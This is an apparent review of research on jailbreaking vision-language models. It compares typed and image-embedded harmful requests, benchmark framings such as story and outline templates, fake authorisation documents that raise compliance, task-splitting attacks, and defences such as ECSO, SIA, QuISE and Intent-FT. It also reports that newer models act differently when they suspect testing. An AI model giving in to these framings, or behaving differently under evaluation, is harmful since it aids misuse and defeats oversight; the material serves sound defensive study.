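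A model can answer a request written in an image even if it reads the text imperfectly. LLaVA-1.5 could not reliably transcribe the text in FigStep images, but when Ren and colleagues matched its image tokens to the nearest words in its vocabulary, they found fragments such as "method" and "illegal". The model gave harmful help on 48% of the requests, so it must have understood those well enough to answer them.

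Ren and colleagues suggest that good text recognition makes models more resistant to these attacks, but their results give mixed support at best. InternVL2.5 and Qwen2.5-VL both read the images accurately, yet Qwen gave harmful help more often than LLaVA did. Accurate reading can help a model recognise a harmful request, but it also enables the model to answer it.

### Distortion can weaken refusal before understanding

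Making an image harder to process can make an attack more successful. *Why does weak-OOD help?* examines images that are out of distribution (OOD), meaning unlike those a model saw in training. Zhou and colleagues distorted images to four increasing degrees and found that mild distortion led to more harmful answers than either no distortion or strong distortion.

They used MM-SafetyBench to test GPT-4o mini's understanding and refusal separately. In one test, the model had to say whether an input was harmful. In the other, it received the same kind of input as an ordinary request, and they counted its refusals. The table gives these results as percentages, along with attack success on GPT-4o from a separate test of 200 inputs.

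| Measure | No distortion | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs judged harmful, GPT-4o mini | 38.8 | 37.6 | 37.9 | 35.9 | 34.0 |
| Requests refused, GPT-4o mini | 84.1 | 73.5 | 68.0 | 65.5 | 63.1 |
| Attack success, GPT-4o | 47.5 | 60.5 | 55.0 | 43.5 | 38.0 |

At distortion level 1, refusal fell by 10.6 percentage points, while recognition of harm fell by only 1.2. The model's ability to pick out the key phrases in an image hardly changed. At higher levels, understanding and refusal declined further. GPT-4o eventually gave less help with harmful requests than it had with undistorted images, presumably because it could no longer work out what the user wanted.

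Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to training. Models learn to understand images from very large, varied collections but learn to refuse from much smaller sets of examples, so unfamiliar input disrupts refusal more easily. Their explanation resembles the mismatched generalisation that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed for encoded text. The experiments fit this explanation but did not vary the training, so they cannot confirm it.

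In the table, GPT-4o mini refused 84.1% of the undistorted requests but classed only 38.8% of the inputs as harmful when asked directly. Either it refused many requests for some other reason, or the direct question is a poor test of what it recognises. The small fall in measured recognition is therefore weaker evidence that the model still recognised the requests as harmful.

The researchers also looked inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using 100 requests that the model had refused without distortion. Their score for what they call intent perception is

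intent score = average over layers of cos(h_original, h_distorted),

where each h is a hidden state at the end of the user's instruction. For refusal, they measured how closely the hidden state after the instruction resembled 50 words typical of refusals. As distortion increased, the refusal score fell sharply and the intent score declined gradually.

The intent score measures similarity to the original input, not harmfulness. Suppose the original hidden state is (3, 4), the distorted one is (4, 3), and the harmfulness direction is (−0.6, 0.8). The cosine similarity between the two states is 24/25, or 0.96, which would count as almost perfectly preserved intent. But the projection on the harmfulness direction falls from 1.4 to 0, so a model can have a high intent score even when it no longer recognises the harm.

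The two scores also measure the hidden states against different things, so their rates of decline cannot be compared directly. The researchers chose only requests that Qwen had refused, so any change to the input was likely to lower the refusal rate somewhat.

The theoretical section of *Why does weak-OOD help?* places the model's representation of harmfulness at the end of the whole input and that of refusal at the end of the user's instruction. This reverses the finding it cites from Zhao and colleagues. The paper's measurements use the correct positions, so the error appears to be only in the explanation.

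### Why studies disagree about images

Downer, Craven and colleagues (2025) found in *Text2VLM* that models refused harmful requests less often when the most harmful words were moved from the text into an image and replaced with numbered placeholders. They tested four open models, two versions each of LLaVA-1.6 and VILA-1.5, with requests about cyberattacks, medical harm and hate speech. Refusals fell most clearly for the medical requests. For some of the other requests, the models rarely refused the typed versions, so refusals could not fall much further.

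The models also understood fewer requests when the key words were in an image, including harmless questions that they had answered almost perfectly when typed. Downer and colleagues counted a request as understood if the model either refused it or gave a relevant answer. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 typed harmful requests, gives harmful help on 15 and answers 5 irrelevantly. With the key words in an image, it refuses 40, helps with 25 and answers 35 irrelevantly. Refusals halve, but harmful answers rise by only 10, because most of the requests it no longer refuses get irrelevant answers. Among the requests it understands, the refusal rate falls from 84% to 62%.

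The real models also refused less often among the requests they understood, so poor reading doesn't fully explain the lower refusal rate. The measure of understanding is imperfect, because it would count Llama 3.2 Vision's mistaken privacy refusals as understanding. Downer and colleagues also used another model to shorten any prompt over 200 characters, so the wording sometimes changed along with the format. In a quarter of the 80 examples that people checked, some harmful words had stayed in the typed text.

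In *Lingua-SafetyBench*, Shi, Shao and colleagues (2026) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Their benchmark has 100,440 image-text pairs in ten languages. In about half the pairs, the typed text states the harm and the image is harmless. In the rest, most of the harm is in the image, which may be a picture, written keywords or both. Across 11 open models, attacks succeeded on average 47.18% of the time when the harm was in the text and 32.25% when it was in the image. The rate was 35.49% for images containing only writing and 21.21% for pictures without writing.

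However, the harmful texts and the harmful images contain different requests, which came from different sources. The results for InternVL3.5-8B in English and Chinese show how much this matters:

| Source of the requests | Harm in the image | Harm in the text |
|---|---|---|
| VLGuard, an earlier benchmark | 46.4 | 4.6 |
| Newly generated | 24.0 | 61.0 |
| Whole benchmark | 33.3 | 49.2 |

Harmful images succeeded ten times as often as harmful text when the requests came from VLGuard, but text succeeded far more often when the requests were newly generated. Text had the higher overall success rate (47.18%, against 32.25% for images) largely because newly generated requests make up about two-thirds of the text half. The gap is therefore poor evidence that models are generally more vulnerable to typed requests.

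Whether images or text work better for an attack also depends on the language. Shi and colleagues tested three stronger models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemini 3. In English and Chinese, average attack success was 25.0% with harmful images and 17.6% with harmful text. In the other eight languages, it was 21.9% with images and 29.8% with text. The researchers suggest that models have had less safety training in those languages and may also be worse at understanding them in images. If so, models would be less likely to refuse typed requests, and requests in images would fail more often because the models misread them.

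Much of the remaining conflict arises because the studies compared image prompts with different kinds of typed request. Gong and colleagues compared FigStep with plain questions, which models often refuse, so a jailbreak could raise attack success considerably. Most of Balakrishnan and colleagues' typed prompts were already jailbreaks, and they succeeded often enough that putting them in an image could easily reduce attack success, especially if the image disrupted the trick that made them work.

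A model's age also matters. LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6 inherited their refusals mainly from their language models, according to Ren and colleagues, whereas developers of later models such as Qwen2.5-VL began to include images in safety training. Later models are also better at reading text in images, which makes them more likely to comply with a harmful request if their safety training is weak and more likely to refuse it if that training is strong. But safety does not depend on age alone. Qwen3-VL-4B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025, complied with typed prompts about equally often in a test by Balakrishnan and colleagues. When the same prompts were shown in clear 20-pixel lettering, Qwen complied about three times as often as Claude.

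## Does the wording of a request matter more than where it is written?

Wording matters more on most models. The best evidence is *MMJailBench*, which tested 16 vision-language models on 272 harmful goals, each phrased in six ways and presented both as typed text and as text drawn in an image. It kept the goal and wording the same when comparing typed and drawn requests, whereas other studies often change one or both. On average, changing the wording changed the attack success rate by up to 41 percentage points, while switching between typed and drawn text changed it by 10.

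### How the benchmark works

Each prompt combines a harmful goal, a framing, a picture and a carrier. The framing is the wording around the goal. The carrier is the medium that delivers the request, either typed text or text drawn in an image. The picture adds context, such as a work setting, without changing the goal. The researchers combined every option with every other, which gives

272 goals × 6 framings × 5 kinds of picture × 2 carriers = 16,320 prompts

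for each model, and 261,120 answers in all. Each framing appears with exactly the same goals, pictures and carriers, so these cannot explain why one framing succeeds more often than another.

The goals cover nine areas of harm, including fraud, privacy violations, violence and unlicensed medical advice. The researchers based these areas on earlier benchmarks and AI companies' policies, and removed near-duplicate goals. In the drawn prompts, the lettering appears in the same image as the contextual picture.

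GPT-5 scored the answers from 1 (a refusal or safe reply) to 5 (detailed harmful guidance). An attack counted as successful if the answer scored at least 4, which requires help that someone could act on. GPT-5's instructions were to ignore disclaimers and fictional or academic framing, so a story containing usable instructions counted as a success. Human experts also scored answers, and the overall success rate based on their scores was within 0.3 points of the rate based on GPT-5's.

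### Stories, outlines and essays

The table gives the average attack success rate for each framing across the 16 models.

| Framing | What the prompt asks for | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Story | A fictional or hypothetical scene | 64.4 |
| Structured | A set of stages or sections to complete | 60.0 |
| Academic | A scholarly analysis of the topic | 57.3 |
| Code | The procedure written as code or comments | 37.4 |
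| Safety paradox | An indirect discussion of the harm, supposedly for safety reasons | 31.7 |
| System role | Answers from an assumed system identity with its own rules | 23.0 |

The difference between the best and worst framings slightly exaggerates the importance of wording, because the extremes are likely to be further apart with six options than with two. Averaging the difference over every pair of framings gives a fairer comparison with the carrier. That average is about 21 points, so by this measure wording matters about twice as much as the carrier.

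None of the six framings is a plain request, so the results don't show how much any of them improves on asking directly. Each framing is also a single template with a gap for the goal, so a different story template, for example, might do much better or worse than the one used.

The system-role template succeeded 0.1% of the time on InternVL3-8B and never on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 79.6% of the time on GLM-4.6V. Developers may have trained their models against well-known prompts of this type, which could explain the weak results. Role-play can still be harmful, because persona prompts can suppress refusal even when a text-only model recognises the harm. Some of those prompts succeeded far more often than this template.

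The researchers call framing the dominant source of variation, but the goal also matters a great deal. On Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite, the success rate was 95 percentage points higher for the most vulnerable goal than for the least vulnerable one. In 14 of the 16 models, success rates varied over a wider range across goals than across framings. This comparison has the same problem as the previous one, and it is more serious here because there are 272 goals and only six framings. Average success rates for narrower groups of goals are less extreme, ranging from about 27% for sexual content and for unlicensed medical and legal advice to 59% for the misuse of AI agents and automation.

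### Models with different weaknesses

These are the results for half of the models. The first three columns of figures are attack success rates in per cent, and the last is the difference between typed and drawn requests in percentage points.

| Model | Average | Most successful framing | Least successful framing | Difference between carriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.17 | Structured, 8.8 | System role, 0.0 | 3.6 |
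| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.96 | Structured, 32.1 | System role, 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 19.84 | Structured, 29.1 | Safety paradox, 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.50 | Story, 62.9 | System role, 3.2 | 34.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 35.80 | Academic, 59.5 | Safety paradox, 15.2 | 34.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 | 40.64 | Story, 54.9 | Safety paradox, 19.6 | 50.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 59.48 | Academic, 91.4 | System role, 0.7 | 0.8 |
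| GLM-4.6V | 78.38 | Story, 96.3 | Safety paradox, 33.7 | 1.5 |

The success rate for Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed by 90.8 points depending on how the request was worded (the framing), but by only 0.8 points depending on where it was written (the carrier). LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 is the only model for which the carrier made the bigger difference, at 50.5 points compared with 35.3 for framing.

The two safest models are more vulnerable to the structured framing than to framings on average. This framing, like FigStep, asks the model to fill in an outline. It accounted for 60% of the successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 69% of those on GPT-5. On Claude Sonnet 4.5 it succeeded 32.1% of the time, compared with an average of 9% across framings. Someone trying to misuse the model would not choose a framing at random, so 32% is a better guide to the risk.

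### Correcting for misread requests

Drawn requests succeeded 40.59% of the time, compared with 50.70% for typed ones. Models might simply have failed to read some of the drawn requests, as they do when the lettering is too small. The judge therefore also marked answers that showed the model had not understood the task, for example because it only transcribed the image or wrote something meaningless. The corrected success rate leaves these out:

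corrected rate = successful attacks / (all answers − misunderstood requests).

The counts below follow from the published percentages, so they are approximate.

| | Typed | Drawn |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 130,560 | 130,560 |
| Misunderstood requests | 483 (0.37%) | 5,405 (4.14%) |
| Successful attacks | 66,194 | 52,994 |
| Attack success rate | 50.70% | 40.59% |
| Corrected rate | 50.89% | 42.34% |

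For drawn requests, the corrected rate is 52,994 / (130,560 − 5,405), or 42.34%. The correction reduces the difference between carriers from 10.1 to 8.6 percentage points, so the misunderstandings that the judge caught explain only about 15% of the original difference.

The judge may have missed some misunderstandings. It agreed with human experts on 96.3% of answers about whether the model had understood, but this is weak evidence that it catches misunderstandings, which are so rare in the full results that a judge that never reported one would be right about 98% of the time. It scored 0.85 out of 1 on a measure that gives equal weight to understood and misunderstood requests. Still, misunderstandings seem unlikely to explain the whole difference, because models would have to have misunderstood about 20% of the drawn requests, nearly five times as many as the judge reported.

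### Three models account for most of the difference

*MMJailBench* gives the size of each model's difference between carriers, but not which carrier was more successful. For three models, the direction can be worked out from the totals. If we ignore direction, the 16 differences add up to 212.5 points. Typed requests were ahead by 10.11 points on average, so the differences have a net total of 16 × 10.11 = 161.8 points in favour of typing. The differences that favour drawing must then add up to

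(212.5 − 161.8) / 2 = 25.4 points.

Any model with a difference larger than 25.4 points must have been more vulnerable to typed requests. This applies to LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which together contribute about three-quarters of the net total. Across the other 13 models, typed requests succeeded only about 3 points more often than drawn ones. At least two of those 13 must have been more vulnerable to drawn requests, because none has a difference as large as 25.4 points by itself.

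The general finding that drawn requests work less well therefore comes mostly from three models. For the rest, typing or drawing the request makes little difference on average, although the gap for an individual model can reach 20 points in either direction.

LLaVA-OneVision's overall success rate, combined with the difference between its typed and drawn rates, implies that about 67% of typed requests succeeded and 16% of drawn ones. The model may have refused the drawn requests or misread them. The researchers report misunderstandings only for all the models together, with 5,405 drawn requests misunderstood. If all of those were LLaVA-OneVision's, they would make up about two-thirds of the 8,160 drawn requests it received. Misreading could explain much of this model's result, even though it explains little of the average across models.

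### Authorisation documents and other pictures

The contextual pictures also made attacks more successful. The researchers compared the five kinds with three uninformative images and with no picture at all.

| Picture | Attack success (%) | Increase over no picture (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation document | 47.73 | 12.96 |
| Identity card or similar credential | 45.24 | 10.47 |
| Work setting | 44.87 | 10.10 |
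| Person in a professional role | 43.60 | 8.83 |
| Dangerous scene | 43.22 | 8.45 |
| Blank image | 36.96 | 2.19 |
| Random noise | 35.53 | 0.76 |
| Nature photograph | 35.49 | 0.72 |
| None | 34.77 | – |

The content of the picture evidently matters, since uninformative images had little effect on average. Opposite effects might cancel out in that average, because a blank canvas makes some models more cautious and others less so. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, was more cautious when a blank canvas was attached, which fits with its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, being relatively vulnerable without a picture.

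The researchers suggest that documents and credentials make a request look legitimate. A security tester might have a genuine letter permitting an attack on a client's network, but such a letter is easy to fake and the model cannot check it.

The evidence that authority has a special effect is weaker than the evidence that relevant pictures have an effect in general. A picture of a dangerous scene gives the user no authority, yet it added 8.45 points. The authorisation document added only 4.5 points more than the dangerous scene, and in the separate results for each model, the document's average lead was just 1.4 points. The document was the most effective picture for eight of the 16 models, but the least effective for Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-4.1V-9B.

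To see how authority might affect a model internally, the researchers examined Gemma 3 12B, on which authorisation documents had a success rate 7 points higher than dangerous scenes. Just before the answer began, the hidden states for the two kinds of picture differed increasingly in later layers, with the sharpest change at layer 42. A direction computed from some of the examples also separated the two kinds of picture in new examples, in every area of harm. At layer 42, the model's attention to the harmful words in the request was lower when the picture was an authorisation document.

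This is consistent with authority distracting the model from the harm, but the researchers didn't change the hidden states to see whether refusals changed too. The direction might also represent something other than authority, because the two kinds of picture differ in other ways. Documents contain writing, and the researchers made them with a different image generator from the one used for dangerous scenes.

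### Fixed templates and a single judge

The benchmark's prompts do not adapt to the model's answers. A real attacker can reword a request after a refusal or approach the goal gradually over several messages. The success rates therefore compare framings under equal conditions, but they could be far lower than what a persistent attacker would achieve.

GPT-5 was also both the judge and the best-scoring model, and models can favour their own answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that the model graded conversations slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. The comparison with human experts might not reveal such a bias in *MMJailBench*, since GPT-5 wrote only one-sixteenth of the answers. But slight leniency could not explain the gap between 2% for GPT-5 and 78% for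 GLM-4.6V. It matters more for the comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the gap is 7 points.

### Robustness in late 2026

The leading models of late 2026 resist known jailbreaks better than most models in the benchmark, but their developers still report vulnerability to legitimate-looking wording and regressions between versions. It is harder to say whether placing a request in an image instead of typing it matters much for these models, because most published tests don't compare the two.

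OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from a test of harmful requests that combine text and images. GPT-6 Astra generally gave safe answers more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It did worse in the hate category, but the difference was not statistically significant. The test doesn't isolate the effect of moving the same words from text into an image.

The gains on jailbreaks were larger. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card describes a similar test that also covers biology and violence. The prompts in that test came from AI attackers instructed to break earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly, and the test probably overstates the improvement on new attacks. OpenAI partly addressed this by taking half of the prompts from an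 attacker it had not used in Astra's training.

OpenAI also tested models against attackers that adapt over several messages, which *MMJailBench* does not include. A model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in every attempt, which is much harder than resisting one. Astra did better on this test than earlier OpenAI models, even though the attackers were quite different from those used to train it.

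These results describe the model without the classifiers that OpenAI adds in its products. Progress has also been uneven. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after seeing the models become less resistant to jailbreaks. He adds that this only partly solved the problem.

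Anthropic tested plain harmful and harmless requests in seven languages, both through its programming interface with no system prompt and with the claude.ai system prompt. A system prompt is a set of instructions the developer places before the conversation. Each cell gives the percentage without the system prompt, then with it.

| Model | Harmful requests answered safely | Harmless requests refused |
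|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67 → 99.53 | 0 → 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34 → 98.54 | 0.09 → 0.47 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94 → 99.54 | 0.01 → 0.59 |

For Fable 5.1, the system prompt reduced unsafe answers from 5.33% to 0.47%. The developer's wording can therefore affect safety, as the user's can. Anthropic graded strictly, and many of the answers it marked unsafe refused the explicit request but then gave related practical details in the name of reducing harm.

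Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more susceptible than Mythos 5 to wording that made a harmful request look legitimate. For example, it was slightly more willing to speak as an extremist when the user presented this as an academic or historical exercise. Anthropic had noticed a similar weakness to fiction and role-play in Claude Opus 5. These problems were not widespread, but they involved the same kinds of wording that were most effective in *MMJailBench*.

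Mythos 5.1 also accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation more readily than Opus 5 did. This resembles the effect of authorisation documents, although Anthropic's result is not specific to images. The system card has no separate section on harmful requests with images.

Some attackers never reveal their harmful goal, so they don't need a persuasive framing. Outside testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get help with cyberattacks from Fable 5.1 with its safeguards active. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the goal. In ten sessions, the testers got partial help by dividing the task into requests that each looked defensive or educational. Four of those sessions led to a working attack, but only after a weaker model had supplied the critical steps. Because no single request needs to look harmful, making models better at judging individual requests might not stop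 this approach.

In November, Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2, which it describes in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In early testing, Fable 5.2's safety classifiers blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If the safeguards are just as robust, as Anthropic says, most of the reduction came from blocking fewer harmless requests.

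Google publishes a separate safety figure for images, but only as a change from an earlier model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* gives −0.33% compared with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and its *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* gives −2.3% compared with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google labels small increases on its other safety tests "non-egregious", which suggests that the figures count violations and that these decreases are improvements. Yet attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 30.5% of the time in *MMJailBench*, so an improvement on the previous model doesn't show that a model is hard to jailbreak.

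*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (XSafeAI, 2026; results on the report's website) independently tested slightly older models on text and image inputs. GPT-5.2 did best on the image benchmarks, with 92.14% of its answers judged safe. The models handled SIUO's harmful combinations of text and image well but had more trouble with memes whose harm depends on cultural knowledge, where scores fell as low as 44%. They often blocked fixed jailbreak templates, but attacks that developed over several messages succeeded much more often.

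Newer models may also behave differently because they suspect they are being tested. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra, and Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. These models might find it especially easy to recognise a benchmark that repeats six fixed templates thousands of times.

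## Which defences suit which failure?

A defence can help a model read a picture correctly, recognise that a request is harmful, or refuse once it has recognised the harm. The right defence depends on which of these steps failed. Every defence also has a drawback, usually over-refusal, although one that changes how the model reads pictures can instead make it answer fewer questions correctly.

### Telling a model to ignore text

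The simplest defence against a classic typographic attack is an instruction to the model. *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (2024) tested three instructions on LLaVA-1.5-13B, with questions that involved recognising, describing, counting and reasoning about objects. Without an instruction, misleading words in the picture cut the model's accuracy from 87.3% to 45.2%. The researchers tried each instruction with and without a phrase telling the model not to let text in the image affect it. Each cell gives the accuracy in per cent without the phrase, then with it.

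| Instruction | Ordinary images | Images with misleading words |
|---|---|---|
| Focus on the visual content | 88.6 → 87.1 | 57.0 → 57.1 |
| Describe the image, then answer | 93.4 → 93.0 | 69.3 → 77.3 |
| Describe it in detail, add more detail, then answer | 92.3 → 92.0 | 74.0 → 78.1 |

The phrase had almost no effect with the first instruction. The gap between the two kinds of image narrowed by 1.5 points because accuracy on ordinary images fell, though the paper counts this as an improvement. The phrase helped more when the model also described the picture, but even the best combination left a gap of 14 points.

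In *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to misleading logos. They prompted the model to describe any suspicious text or graphics before answering, which reduced attack success by up to 15%.

Ignoring text doesn't work as a defence when the user needs that text, for example to check a price or the dose on a medicine label. *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* includes a task in which each image contains a printed arithmetic problem and a misleading number. A model that ignored all the text couldn't solve the problem, so it has to work out which text matters.

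An instruction could instead vary with the question. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) applies this idea to the image encoder by giving it a typed instruction along with the picture. One instruction makes the encoder ignore text in the picture, which improves its resistance to typographic attacks, and another makes it represent that text.

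Switching off the encoder's text-reading heads does not offer this choice. Hufe and colleagues recommend it for safety-critical uses where the risk of manipulation outweighs the value of reading text. This defence might suit a skin-lesion classifier, but not an assistant that reads receipts.

### Replacing text that could mislead

QuISE, which Lu and colleagues published in August 2026, changes the image and leaves the model alone. It has three steps:

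1. The model lists the text in the image and picks out any that might affect its answer. A separate program locates that text.
2. QuISE makes two copies of the image. In each, it replaces the selected text with words that have nothing to do with the question or the picture, using different words in the two copies.
3. The model answers the question for both copies. If the two answers are valid and agree, QuISE returns that answer. Otherwise, it returns the model's answer to the original image.

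Suppose an image shows an apple with a label reading "iPod", and the label reads "theory" in one copy and "custom" in the other. If the user asks what the object is, the model should answer "apple" for both copies. If the user asks what the label says, the two answers will differ, so QuISE returns the original answer, "iPod".

The researchers tested QuISE on 8,558 attacked images. The recovery rate is the share of errors caused by the attack that the defence corrects, and the harm rate is the share of correct answers that it makes wrong. All figures are percentages, and the prompting column refers to the method of Qraitem and colleagues.

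| Model | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, prompting | Accuracy, QuISE | Recovery rate, QuISE | Harm rate, QuISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.8 | 52.0 | 78.0 | 73.9 | 0.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 43.8 | 46.2 | 73.3 | 75.0 | 0.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 33.2 | 45.2 | 63.4 | 70.3 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 72.7 | 71.9 | 85.8 | 67.9 | 0.8 |

Prompting corrected only 19% to 29% of the errors and made 2% to 13% of the correct answers wrong. QuISE was much better, but when a model had written the text to suit the picture, it raised InternVL3.5's accuracy from 4.5% to only 39.2%.

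The harm rate doesn't measure the main drawback, which is lower scores on ordinary images when the question is about the text. On 1,000 such questions, Qwen2.5-VL kept about 80% of its usual score. Deleting the selected text was about as effective against attacks, but the three open models kept 37 to 42 percentage points less of their usual scores. The agreement rule is important because Qwen2.5-VL kept only 40% of its usual score with one edited copy instead of two.

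The remaining loss may come from cases where both copies lead to the same wrong answer. For example, if a brightly lit shop has a sign saying "closed" and QuISE replaces the word, the model might answer "open" both times. When the question did not depend on text, QuISE turned no correct answers into wrong ones in 9,006 trials.

Lu and colleagues did not test QuISE on harmful requests, and it would probably fail against a typographic jailbreak. QuISE would replace the text containing the harmful request with different words in each copy. The model would then give two unrelated answers, and QuISE would return the original, harmful answer.

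### Checking the answer and removing the image

Other defences are for models that can recognise harm but don't refuse. An early one was ECSO, which Gou, Chen and colleagues introduced in *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (2024). They gave five models harmful typed requests paired with harmless images. Four answered safely only about 20% of the time, but without the images all five answered safely nearly every time. Even with the image present, LLaVA-1.5-7B could tell whether its own answers were safe with more than 95% accuracy.

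ECSO has the model answer normally and then judge whether its answer is harmful. If it is, the model captions the image with the details the question requires, then answers again using the caption instead of the image. Any harmful content in the image is now text, which the language model is better at refusing.

When harmful keywords were written in images, ECSO raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's share of safe answers from 48.1% to 90.3%, averaged over eight kinds of harm. (The paper prints the first average as 31.7%, which does not match its figures for each kind.) The researchers left out five other kinds because even text-only models handled them badly, and ECSO cannot restore refusals that the language model never had. The second prompt also asks for a harmless and ethical answer, which may explain why the share of safe answers with ECSO was higher than the 81.9% for typed requests alone.

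The check wrongly flagged up to 4.6% of harmless requests, depending on the model and test. When harmful requests are rare, even this error rate can make most flags wrong. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and the check catches 90 of them. If it also flags 4.6% of the 9,900 harmless requests, or about 455, then about five out of six flags are wrong. ECSO limits the damage by answering flagged requests from the caption instead of refusing them, and scores on ordinary tasks hardly changed.

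ECSO can miss harm that depends on how the text and picture relate, because the answer may look harmless by itself. *SIA* (Na, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) tested ECSO on SIUO, the benchmark of combined harm. With ECSO, the share of safe answers fell from 19.3% to 17.4% on LLaVA-1.6-7B, rose from 28.1% to 30.5% on Gemma 3 4B, and stayed at 31.1% on Mistral Small 3.2. A caption can also repeat a misreading. If a model mistakes a weapon labelled "banana" for a banana, its caption will contain nothing for the language model to refuse.

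Later methods such as JRS-Rem, ShiftDC and HARC require access to the model's hidden states or parameters, whereas ECSO needs only prompts.

### Inferring the intent before answering

SIA, proposed by Na and colleagues, is meant for cases where the model misses the harm. It needs no training. The model first captions the image, describing only what is visible. It then uses the caption and question to state the user's likely intent and give reasons, following five worked examples in the prompt. Finally, it answers using the image, caption, question and stated intent.

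The table shows the percentage of safe answers before and after SIA. Effectiveness measures how useful the answers are. The HoliSafe column covers only harmless images with harmless text.

| Model | SIUO, safe | SIUO, effectiveness | HoliSafe, safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 19.3 → 51.5 | 92.2 → 77.8 | 33.1 → 57.9 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 31.1 → 55.7 | 92.8 → 92.2 | 24.9 → 49.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 28.1 → 62.3 | 93.4 → 97.6 | 25.6 → 65.6 |

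These are large improvements, but 38% to 49% of the answers on SIUO were still unsafe. Inferring the intent also produced only part of the gains. Adding the caption alone raised LLaVA's share of safe answers to 36.5% and Gemma's to 48.5%, which is more than half of the total improvement for both. The final prompt also asks for a safe and responsible answer, which may have helped.

Na and colleagues did not measure over-refusal on a set of harmless requests, so it is uncertain how often their defence would refuse them. LLaVA's fall in effectiveness is one warning sign, and a worked example in the prompt is another. In the example, someone asks what the signs on the left say at a political rally. The example treats this as a possible attempt to target people for their politics, although the user may only want to read the signs.

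### Training a model to state the intent

*Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2025) introduces Intent-FT, which trains text-only models to state the intent behind a request before answering it. The training data include 100 jailbreak prompts, each paired with an explanation of the real request behind it, followed by a safe answer. They also include harmless prompts, five times as many in most of the experiments, each paired with a statement of intent and a normal answer. After training, a marker at the end of each request prompts the model to state the intent.

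The researchers tested the method on 100 harmful requests, using several attacks. In one, a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request. Another combines a fixed template with text that a program adjusts to make the attack work. The table gives attack success rates in per cent. It also includes a simpler defence that requires no training and asks for the intent in the prompt.

| Model | Attack | No defence | Prompt asking for intent | Intent-FT |
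|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Rewriting | 88 | 32 | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Adjusted template | 90 | 17 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Rewriting | 99 | 89 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Adjusted template | 99 | 92 | 49 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Rewriting | 98 | 60 | 40 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Adjusted template | 63 | 48 | 0 |

Intent-FT did better than the prompt in every row, but an attack counted as successful only if the answer received the maximum harm score of 10. In the worst case, Qwen with the adjusted template, 49% of answers scored 10 and the average across all answers was 7.5. The other answers therefore averaged about 5, so many probably contained some harmful help.

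The template attack may also have been weaker against Intent-FT. It normally adjusts its text according to how likely the model is to begin with an agreeable reply, but Intent-FT models begin by stating the intent. The researchers therefore had to adjust the text using a cruder signal, whether the answer contained a refusal phrase.

In a test of 250 harmless requests with alarming wording, such as a question about how to "smash" an exam, Intent-FT lowered over-refusal on Llama and GPT-4.1 mini, while ordinary safety training substantially increased it. Yeo and colleagues think Intent-FT avoided this increase because its training data do not label requests as harmful or harmless, so the model learns to identify a request's purpose without becoming more likely to treat it as harmful. The result might not hold for vision-language models, since some of them refuse more borderline requests when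 the user attaches a blank image.

### Does the stated intent govern the answer?

A model can misstate the intent of a request, or state it correctly and still comply. Yeo and colleagues found examples of both in models that they had prompted, but not trained, to state the intent. Qwen accepted one attacker's story that the information was for a novel and gave the harmful help. A Llama model that the researchers had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests correctly described one as harmful but complied anyway.

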